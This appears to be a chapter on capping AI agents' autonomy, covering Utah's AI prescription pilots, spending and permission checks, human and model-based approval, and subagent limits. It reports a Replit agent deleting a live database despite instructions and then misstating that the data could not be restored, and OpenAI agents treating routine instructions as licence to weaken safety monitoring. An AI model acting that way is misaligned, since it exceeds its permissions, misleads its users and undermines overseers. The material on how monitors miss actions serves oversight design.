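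That may be enough for acne creams, where most mistakes are easy to correct. At 95% agreement, a doctor reviewing 500 cases would disagree with 25 prescriptions that patients had already received. The state set stricter targets for Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests, which a doctor checks in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which doctors check afterwards.

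An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often doctors agree with each other. A rate of 95% is impressive if two dermatologists agree 90% of the time, but poor if they agree 99% of the time. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office expects companies to publish this comparison, along with the results that triggered each move to a new stage. Nolla's first stage could supply the comparison with little extra work, because two doctors already review each case. The rate also counts every disagreement equally, although choosing a slightly weak cream matters much less than overlooking a pregnancy. Reviewers should therefore report serious errors separately.

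The evidence should also match the scope of the new permission. Doctronic, another company in Utah's programme, has an AI that renews prescriptions from a list of nearly 200 medicines. Under the original agreement, the company could apply to move beyond advance review of every prescription after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one per medicine. The state now requires 250 within each group of medicines, and each group advances separately.

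Hard stops present a similar problem. Nolla's first 100 patients may include few who are pregnant, so a record of no missed hard stops could mean that few cases called for one. Testers can submit invented patients who should trigger each hard stop. Utah's independent auditors stress-test these safeguards, and the results should count towards each step.

Who does the measuring also matters, since a company gains from moving to the next stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's AI generally matched doctors' judgement in its first five months. But the sample was small and the company's own doctors supplied the data. The state has since begun an independent review.

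### What should tighten the cap again

In Utah, a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event sends a pilot back to full human review, and the company must report the event within 24 hours. These triggers suit sudden failures, but an AI can also get worse gradually. The office's application form, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, asks companies how they would return to an earlier stage if performance declined. A good answer needs to include a numerical threshold for that return, set before performance starts to decline.

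Suppose Nolla reaches the third stage and issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, of which a doctor reviews 100. If the AI still agrees with doctors 95% of the time, the average month has five disagreements. Chance would produce six or more in about 38% of months, so a limit of five would cause frequent false alarms. If ten disagreements triggered a return to full review, only about 3% of months would have a false alarm. If agreement fell to 85%, the rule would trigger in about 94% of months. But if Nolla issued only 100 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would contain ten cases, too few for this test. The rule should therefore set a minimum number of reviews as well as a percentage.

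The cap should be tightened whenever the system changes, even if nothing has gone wrong. A new model may make different mistakes, so the old model's record no longer applies. The same is true of new medicines and new kinds of patient. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that he hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13. Those patients should start at the first stage, whatever the results for adults.

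Outsiders also need a way to ask for tighter limits. In a letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending Doctronic's pilot immediately and complained that the state had not consulted it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply the next day, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). The pilot continued, but the board has since set up a working group that reviews new proposals with the office, and the state has removed two drugs from Doctronic's list.

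For pacing, the minimum length of each stage may matter more than the performance targets. A better model will meet the targets more easily, so they slow it less. Even a perfect model would need at least 12 weeks to move from full advance review to monthly sampling. A regulator who wanted slower change could lengthen the stages.

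## Limits on spending, running code and other actions

A threshold restrains an agent only if something blocks the action that would cross it. Usually, ordinary software between the model and its tools does the blocking. This software can limit what an agent spends, what code it runs and which records it accesses.

### From request to action

Suppose a small theatre uses an AI agent to order supplies and look after its ticket website. A projector lamp fails, and the manager asks the agent to replace it for less than $300.

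1. The model finds a lamp for $240 and writes a tool call naming the item, the seller and the price.
2. Software outside the model compares the call with the theatre's rules and with facts such as how much the agent has already spent that day.
3. This policy check returns one of three answers: allow, deny or ask. "Ask" triggers an approval gate.
4. If the answer is "allow", or the manager agrees, the software places the order. Otherwise it tells the model that the request failed, and the model may try something else.
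5. The software logs the request, the answer, the rule behind it and the result, in a file the agent can't edit.

The theatre's rules might produce these answers:

| Request | Answer | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy the lamp from a regular supplier | Allow | The price and the seller are within the limits |
| Buy the same lamp from an unknown seller | Ask | The manager may know whether the seller is honest |
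| Change the bank account that receives ticket money | Deny | The agent's job never requires it |
| Use a tool that the rules don't mention | Deny | Nobody has decided that it is safe |

The last row matters most for an autonomy cap because a better model may attempt actions that nobody imagined when writing the rules. If the check denies every action the rules don't mention, the model's new abilities don't give it new permissions.

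The timing of the check also matters, because an approval can go out of date. In Shajari's example, a system approves a trading order under version 41 of an agent's authority and puts it in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit for the agent, which creates version 42. The last checkpoint before the market should reject the order because it was approved under version 41. The theatre's manager would want the same if she cut the spending limit to $200 while the lamp was on back order.

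### Why an instruction is weaker than a check

The manager could instead write "never spend more than $300" in the agent's instructions. The model receives that sentence as text, together with the task, the results of earlier steps and whatever the seller's web page contains, all of which affect what it does next. If it ignores the limit once in every 1,000 purchases, and 10,000 theatres use it for one purchase each, about ten will overspend. The next model may have a different failure rate, which nobody will know until somebody tests it. A policy check written in ordinary code returns the same answer to the same request every time, whichever model sent it.

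But a check can apply only the rules someone has written into it. It can confirm that $240 is less than $300 but may not detect that the lamp doesn't fit the projector. "Buy a lamp that fits, and don't waste money" is easy to write as an instruction but hard to code. The theatre needs both instructions and checks, with checks on whatever it must get right.

Employees face a third kind of restraint. As Shajari points out, someone with the access and formal permission to do something may still hold back because it seems unwise in the circumstances or could end their career. An AI agent has no career to protect, so an organisation that replaces an employee with one has to turn some of that restraint into explicit rules. Shajari also warns that adding a requirement to a policy doesn't by itself make it a protection. The software can't enforce a requirement if it can't observe whether the agent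 met it.

### Spending

Online payment systems are designed for a person to click "buy". The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an open standard for purchases that an AI agent makes instead. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, relies on mandates, which are signed digital records of what an agent may buy and how it may pay.

A mandate can cover purchases made while the user is away. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying two concert tickets near the stage, as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The agent drafts the mandate's terms, and a separate screen shows them to the user, who signs by confirming with a fingerprint or similar. The signature means any later change to the terms can be detected. When the tickets go on sale, the agent signs a second mandate for that exact purchase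 and presents it with the first. The merchant checks the items against the user's terms, and the company that supplies the card details checks the payment. If the merchant is unsure what the user wanted, it can ask her to come back and confirm.

The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. Every check must run in deterministic code, which gives the same output for the same input, even if a company uses a language model for other parts of the sale. The screen where the user gives consent must not use a language model at all.

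AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets users restrict the amount of each payment, the total budget, the payees, the payment method, the date, and how often the agent may pay. As with the wholesaler's rules, a limit on each payment needs to be combined with a total budget, and the budget works only if whoever verifies the mandate keeps a running total of earlier payments.

AP2 therefore lets users set a spending limit but doesn't specify the amount. Even the expiry time is optional in the mandate's format, although the specification recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task. One company may also fill several of the protocol's roles, or all of them, in which case no outsider checks the purchase. Because the agent drafts the terms, a user who doesn't read them could sign for a larger budget than she intended.

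Stripe, a payment company, has a narrower scheme. Its *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a shared payment token, which lets one seller charge a customer's card without seeing the card number. The token has a maximum amount and an expiry time, and the agent can cancel it. The sample in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* allows a charge of up to $10 and expires after 24 hours. These limits protect the buyer from a seller who tries to charge too much. They offer less protection from the agent, because the agent sets the maximum to match the purchase, such as $900 for a $900 lamp.

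Other schemes aim to tell payment companies more about the agent or its instructions. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the card-standards body EMVCo is developing a way to share what a consumer authorised an agent to do. Visa, Mastercard and Ant International are working on common standards for identifying agents, according to The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent* (2026). Identifying an agent wouldn't by itself limit its spending, because a bank could know which agent was paying without knowing what its user had authorised.

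In these schemes, the user or the shopping application sets the spending limit and can raise it later. Such a limit is enough to prevent many mistakes, but an autonomy cap would require a bank or regulator to set a ceiling that users couldn't raise.

### A precedent in automated trading

US stockbrokers have worked under a rule of this kind since 2011. The market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010, covers any broker that sends orders to an exchange or lets customers send them through its connection. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires the broker to have controls designed to reject an order before it reaches the market if the order would take the broker or a customer over a pre-set credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look like errors because of their price or size, or because they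 duplicate earlier ones. The financial controls must stay under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so customers can't loosen them. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker without such controls. Knight had updated the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician copied the new code to only seven of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and orders for a new trading programme reactivated it. An earlier change had disconnected that code from the counter that showed when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending orders.

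In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and about $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not connected it to the software that sent orders. At the average rate that morning, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

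Knight's software was much simpler than an AI agent and followed its code exactly, but its failure shows why limits on fast-acting agents have to work automatically. A person can't review 1,500 trades a second. An automatic limit would not have fixed the eighth server, but it could have made the loss far smaller.

The rule did not prevent Knight's trading loss either, although it had applied for more than a year and Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met it. In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of the loss, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Brokers still make related mistakes. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, which supervises US brokers, lists firms that set unreasonable limits for their type of business, had no proper procedure for approving changes to limits during the day, or didn't make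 sure that temporary increases ended.

Two features of the rule would suit AI agents. It holds the company that provides the connection responsible, which is easier than supervising everyone who uses it. For agents, that company might be a bank, a card network or a cloud provider. The rule also requires a limit on the total as well as on each order. It is less useful for pacing, though. It made automated trading safer but did not cap the overall amount, because brokers choose their own limits and can raise them as they grow.

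### Running and releasing code

A list of permitted tools does little to confine an agent that can run code, so the usual protection is a sandbox, a restricted environment where a program can reach only approved files and network connections.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses such limits. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives examples of agents that can only read files and others that can also write to the project's workspace. If an action needs fresh approval while nobody is available to give it, as in an overnight run, the action fails and Codex reports the error. These limits are defaults that users can override, because they can change the sandbox and approval settings during a session, including with an option called "yolo".

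A sandbox contains the code only while the agent is working on it, and the theatre's new seat map eventually has to reach the public website. Companies therefore keep a test system, with copied or invented data, separate from the live system that customers use. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly kept using test data from a weekend exercise when live trading began on Monday, which cost nearly $7.5 million.

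In July 2025, an AI agent from the company Replit deleted a live database holding records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune reported. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs. He was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no more changes without permission. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. The instruction failed because the agent could still change the live database. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company was introducing automatic separation of test and live databases, so that protecting live data would no longer depend on the agent following instructions.

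A company can place a release gate, an approval gate for new software, between the test system and the live one. The theatre's gate might require that all tests pass and that a web developer approves the change. The SEC thought a check as simple as a written procedure for a second look could have saved Knight by revealing the missed server.

The release can also be gradual. Say the theatre's website sells 200 tickets an hour, and the new seat map charges the wrong price. An hour's delay in noticing affects 200 tickets if every visitor gets the new version, but only about ten if 5% of visitors get it at first. Restoring the old version should then fix the problem, but companies need to test that step as well. During the crisis, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which reactivated the old code on those servers too and made the losses worse.

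A release gate keeps part of the work at human speed, but the company decides what counts as one release. If each approval takes an hour, an agent might combine ten small changes into one large one, which would save nine hours but be harder to review. A cap that relies on release gates would also need to limit how much one approval can cover.

Sandboxes can have flaws, as OpenAI's July incident showed. A company that expects a sandbox to fail occasionally should keep anything valuable, such as a working password for the live system, out of the agent's reach.

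### Access to accounts and data

The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its task requires. Suppose one of a theatre's 8,000 customers asks for a refund. The agent needs only that customer's booking and the power to refund that ticket. Many systems make it easier to give the agent an administrator's password, which would let it read and delete all 8,000 records.

Expiry dates limit how long access lasts. If an agent handles refunds for an hour each morning, a digital key that works only during that hour is useless to a thief for the other 23. AP2's sample mandate for a purchase without the user present lasts one hour. But Knight lost its $460 million in 45 minutes, so a short expiry also needs a limit on amounts.

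Another problem is that an agent often logs in as its user. The website can't tell them apart, so it gives the agent everything the person may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes a solution that extends the technology behind "sign in with" buttons. The agent would present three linked digital tokens:

- one that identifies the user
- one that identifies the agent
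- one in which the user delegates specific powers to that agent

The website could then tell that the theatre's agent is acting for the manager and may refund tickets but not change prices. The website would enforce that limit itself, and the manager could withdraw the delegation without changing her own password. South and colleagues also suggest that users describe permissions in ordinary language, which software would turn into precise rules that people can inspect. AP2's mandates apply much the same idea to shopping.

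Delegation of this kind proves that a user gave permission, which would help settle who is responsible when something goes wrong, but it doesn't show that a particular action is sensible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book by Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), makes a related distinction between access control, which governs the data a system can reach, and action control, which governs what it does at the moment it acts. For example, a valid token gets the agent into the booking system, but the policy check determines whether it should refund 400 tickets at three in the morning.

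### Where these limits fail

People often give an agent broader permissions than it needs from the start, because narrow ones take longer to write and every refused request interrupts the work. If the theatre's largest purchase in six months was $310, a $5,000 limit mostly adds room for mistakes. The manager can easily correct this by checking the log and reducing the agent's permissions to what it has used. A seasonal task might then fail the first time it comes round, which is acceptable if the agent asks a person when that happens.

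Checks on single actions also miss the harmful combinations that concern Osogami. Knight's software compared the price of each customer order with the market, but the problem was the number of orders, and Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the software with those entering it. The theatre's agent might have permission to read customers' bookings and to email suppliers, which together could let it send 8,000 people's details to a stranger. A better rule would depend on what the agent has already done, for example by requiring approval for any outside email after it has opened the customer list. Such rules would stop some harmless emails, and they would only cover dangerous combinations that someone had anticipated.

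The third failure arises because people leave things out of their instructions, and an agent may assume it has more permission than they meant to give. A manager who tells an agent to "get the website working, whatever it takes" probably doesn't mean that it may switch off the software that monitors it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported.

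A policy check helps because it takes permissions from a written list, so a vague request can't add to them. This works only if the agent can't edit the list. The agent should have no authority over the rules, the monitoring or the log, and any change to them should require a person's approval, even when the agent's task is to maintain the system that runs them.

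## Human approval and how well people do it

Most of the limits described so far leave the final decision to a person. Software can hold a $5,000 payment, but somebody still has to decide whether to send it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed building AI systems around that decision in a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023). He worried that even if AI did what its developers intended, people would hand it one decision after another because companies run by AI are faster. He proposed a "leash" that would require the AI to ask a person before any consequential act, such as making a large transaction or firing an employee.

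The person approving an act would have to understand the reasons for it and its costs and benefits, not just click "OK", so the AI might need to teach her the background first, or even quiz her. Schulman thought developers could start requiring approval at once, since an assistant that asks before it spends money or hands over a password also gives some protection against phishing. He expected heavy pressure to drop the requirement because it slows work down. He was even more worried that regulators, once involved, would stop AI from doing jobs it ought to do.

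In Schulman's version, the model enforces the limit on its own autonomy, so the limit is as unreliable as any other instruction to a model. Ordinary software can instead enforce the pause for human approval, but it can't make the reviewer think about what they are approving.

### How many reviewers a cap needs

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each agent makes 6 requests an hour, and a reviewer needs 2 minutes for each request. The number of reviewers who must be at work is:

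Reviewers = agents × requests per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

That comes to 200 reviewers working at any one time. If the agents run day and night and each reviewer works 40 of the week's 168 hours, the company has to employ 840 people. If it sends only 5% of requests to a person, it needs 10 reviewers working at any one time.

Most people take less than two minutes to decide on an agent's request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed volunteers who approved or refused such requests. With an ordinary prompt, the median decision took 16 seconds. A review of the kind Schulman wanted might take 20 minutes.

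| What people review | Time per request | Reviewers at work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every request | 2 minutes | 200 |
| Every request | 16 seconds | 27 |
| 5% of requests | 2 minutes | 10 |
| 5% of requests | 20 minutes, with an explanation and a quiz | 100 |

If the agents become ten times as fast and make 60 requests an hour, the first figure rises to 2,000. In the speed-up formula, reviewing time is part of the work that stays at human speed, and the easiest way to shorten it is to let reviewers hurry. A rule that requires only a person's approval doesn't prevent this.

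### How people supervise a coding agent

The most detailed public figures on everyday supervision come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, researchers could follow whole sessions and measure how long the agent worked before it stopped. They also sampled 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents of all kinds, but they could only look at each call separately and used Anthropic's own model to classify the calls.

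At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns, the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping, while new users did so in 5%.

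The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat as many new users arrived. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic infers that existing models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them (a deployment overhang). Within the company, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

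The study gives better evidence that an overhang exists than of how large it is. Anthropic mentions METR's estimate that one of its models, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That figure measures how hard the task is, so it can't be compared directly with a running time of 45 minutes. The overhang also came from default settings and users' caution, not from a rule, so it could shrink as people got used to the product.

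Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. By June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and the share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Some of these rules cover a whole programming language, so in practice the agent can run anything it writes.

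### Less oversight, or a different kind?

Anthropic interprets its February figures as a change in how users oversee agents as they gain experience. New users who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, give this interpretation some support. The 17 experienced developers they interviewed set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it live and reviewed the results afterwards, and a count of approvals would miss most of this oversight.

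The other reading is that oversight is weakening. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that experienced developers trust an agent's plan to match what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than growing trust.

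The rise in interruptions does not clearly show that users are more vigilant. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about preventing harm. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder work. On customers' agents, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where a mistake is probably harder to spot.

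Both readings can be true of the same developer, who may watch closely one day and hardly at all a few days later. Settling the question requires knowing how many bad actions people fail to notice. Experiments can measure this because the researchers know which requests are bad, but usage logs don't record it.

### How often people catch a bad request

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants who checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. Approval fatigue is a separate problem, in which people stop paying attention to approval prompts because they have seen too many.

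Anthropic ran the largest test of approval prompts. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Early in a session they blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%. The testers worked in a special environment and had no projects of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than usual. Anthropic published the result while announcing that a model would replace human approval by default, and it had an interest in showing that human reviewers perform poorly.

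People did better in other experiments, but hardly well enough to be relied on. Hossain and colleagues had 80 unpaid volunteers make 960 decisions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. With an ordinary prompt, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. With a screen that repeated the user's original restriction and showed where the file's contents came from, they approved 24%, but they also refused 14% of harmless requests, up from 8%.

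People outside the software industry do no better at judging everyday actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed every action individually allowed these seven 40% of the time, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Not all of these approvals were mistakes. For example, 88% approved the agent's offer to call the airport about a flight, which a traveller may welcome. But 35% also let it read private messages.

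Yan also tested rules written in advance. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, 60% of excessive actions went ahead, compared with 40% for people who had written no rules. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the random assignment, so the rules may not be the only reason for the difference. Participants in every group said they felt very much in control.

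Programmers can also be confident in code they have failed to fix. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the available tests. They failed to fix the fault in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill in the programming language helped, but experience with agents did not. Programmers dealt with 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that reviewers soon stop looking for faults when most of the work they see is good.

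AI can make experts more accurate overall but worse at catching its mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model's help. But when the model's advice came with a citation that seemed to support it, their rate of resisting wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%. Utah uses agreement between doctors and an AI as a reason to loosen a cap, but if the doctors see the AI's prescription before they form their own view, some of that agreement may be deference.

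*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Failures of user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned approval prompts off, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file.

### Green's critique of human oversight

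Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, identified problems with human oversight policies before today's agents existed. For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on software that helps officials decide, for example, whether to hold a defendant before trial. He concluded that most research shows people can't reliably do the oversight these policies require. Worse, he argued, the policies make a faulty algorithm acceptable because a person is nominally in charge, and agencies and suppliers can then blame the frontline official when it goes wrong.

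An approval gate for agents carries the same risk. The log will record the name of a reviewer who had 16 seconds for each request, but may not mention the manager who gave her 1,600 requests that day. Green wants government agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. He doesn't conclude that governments should drop human judgement or ban algorithms.

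For an autonomy cap, that evidence could come from planted requests like the one in Anthropic's experiment. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request gets through about 180 in a six-hour day. If two of each day's requests are harmless fakes that look dangerous, she faces 40 tests in a month of 20 working days, which is enough to tell someone who catches 80% from someone who catches 14%. A regulator could then require a minimum catch rate instead of a signature. The fakes would need to vary, or reviewers would learn to recognise them.

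Anthropic advises governments not to require approval of every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The experiments support its criticism of constant prompts, but they give little reason to think that people who only watch will catch more. Friction is also part of the purpose when the goal is to pace AI. A reviewer who takes two minutes and approves everything still slows the agents down without making them safer. Few companies would willingly pay 200 people for that, which is one reason Schulman expected pressure to remove such limits.

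### Fewer gates and larger decisions

The simplest remedy is to ask less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes that the policy check deny an action, allow it or ask a human, depending on how much damage the action could do and whether it can be undone. A sandbox also reduces the number of requests, because the agent can work freely inside it. Anthropic found that a sandbox cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). With the same reduction, the company with 1,000 agents would need 32 reviewers instead of 200.

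Asking people to approve fewer requests can also stop more of the dangerous ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, so the company's agents make six dangerous requests an hour. Reviewers who see every request and catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones stop fewer than one of the six. Now suppose a filter sends reviewers only 5% of requests, including 80% of the dangerous ones. They would stop as many as before if they caught 17% of the dangerous requests they saw, and about three times as many if they caught half. However, the dangerous requests that the filter misses go through without review, and a filter that judges each action separately would probably let report.csv through.

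Reviewers can also make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste, such as preferring a different design, but people are evidently reading the plans. Approving a plan limits the agent only if it follows the plan, so software has to compare each action with the approved plan. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) similarly suggests that people oversee changes to the terms of the job rather than each action.

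Actions that can wait can be reviewed in batches. If the wholesaler's owner looks at 20 payments together, she may notice that nine of them go to the same new account, which she could easily miss if she reviewed them one at a time. But she can also approve 20 mistakes with one click. If the batch takes her ten minutes, each request takes 30 seconds, and at that rate the company with 1,000 agents would need 50 reviewers.

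These remedies affect pacing differently. Cutting the share of steps that need approval from 100% to 5% removes most of the human time from the work, so a cap with fewer gates may be safer but slow agents much less. Reviewing requests in a daily batch can take little of a reviewer's time and still slow agents a great deal. If each gated step depends on the one before, an agent can take only one such step a day, however fast it is.

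### Handing approval to another model

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic began to have a second model handle routine approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's system. The coding agent works in a sandbox, and when it tries to act outside it, a separate agent reviews the action against the user's request, the security policy and the likely effects, then approves or refuses it. In an example based on use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 agent actions stayed in the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, the coding agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three.

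Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for many Claude Code users in August, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. If the checking model refuses three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, the system asks a person to decide.

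Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands from the 1,053-tester experiment. The tired testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Auto mode does much worse when the user's instructions are vague. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that deliberately left the scope or the risk unclear, and auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. It didn't check edits to project files, which made up more than a third of the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did check, it still missed 70% of the excessive ones. Ji and colleagues point out that their tasks were harder than ordinary use, and Anthropic has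 since strengthened the system.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but treated a vague phrase as permission. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) may not want the agent to overwrite the project's history. Her approval is useful for this kind of decision because she knows what she meant.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that having a model review commands is better than making people constantly click to approve them, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Trębacz and colleagues warn that attackers can mislead their reviewing model, and that it does not protect against an agent that strategically hides its intentions.

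OpenAI describes its system as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent's authority does stay the same, since it still needs approval for the same actions. But its autonomy goes up, because the approval no longer has to come from a person. If the company with 1,000 agents had the same ratio as OpenAI's example, only 25 of its 6,000 hourly requests would reach a person, and one reviewer could handle them. All the approval gates would remain, but they would slow the agents very little. The reviewing model will also get better and faster with each generation, so the limit would loosen as capability grows, which an autonomy cap is meant to prevent.

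A model can support a human limit if it can refuse any request but only a person can approve a short list of actions, such as large payments, changes to live software and changes to the agent's own permissions. If that list covered 5% of requests, the company would again need ten reviewers, or 100 if it wanted them to pass Schulman's quiz. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

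## Limits on agents that start and direct other agents

Many agents can start other agents, so a person who gives one agent a task may soon be supervising dozens. A spending limit that works for one agent can fail if it applies to each subagent separately. Requests from a hundred agents would also overwhelm a reviewer who can keep up with one.

### How an agent delegates

Suppose the publisher of a walking guide asks an agent to check 125 routes for closed paths and out-of-date bus times. This lead agent divides the country into five regions and writes a tool call describing the task for each one. Software outside the model then starts a subagent, a new run of the same model or a different one, with that description as its instructions. Each regional agent starts five district agents in the same way, and each district agent starts five agents that each check one route. The route agents report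 to their district agent, which combines the five reports into one for its regional agent. The lead agent gives the publisher a single summary.

A subagent usually has only the information passed on by its parent, the agent that started it. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* says that most subagents in Claude Code receive the project's standing instructions and a task description, but not the earlier conversation. If the publisher said "don't email any landowners" and the lead agent leaves that out of the task description, the route agents never see it. This separation keeps long search results out of the main conversation, where OpenAI warns that they can make a model less reliable. But it also makes instructions an even weaker safeguard than they are for a single agent.

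Delegation speeds up work because subagents run at the same time. If checking a route takes ten minutes, one agent needs almost 21 hours to check all 125, while 125 agents could finish in ten minutes, plus the time it takes to divide the job and combine the reports. Delegation also multiplies authority because every subagent can act. If each one may email outsiders, the publisher has 125 agents writing to people for her at the bottom layer alone, and she sees only a summary compiled from other agents' summaries.

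The publisher's tree contains 155 subagents. If each one makes six requests an hour and each request takes a reviewer two minutes, the publisher needs 31 reviewers working at once to approve every request.

### Five ways to limit a tree of agents

| Limit | What it restricts | What it still allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spawn depth | Layers of subagents below the lead agent | Any number of subagents in each layer |
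| Children per agent | Subagents that one agent may start or have active | More and more layers |
| Number running at once | Subagents at work at the same moment | New subagents whenever old ones finish |
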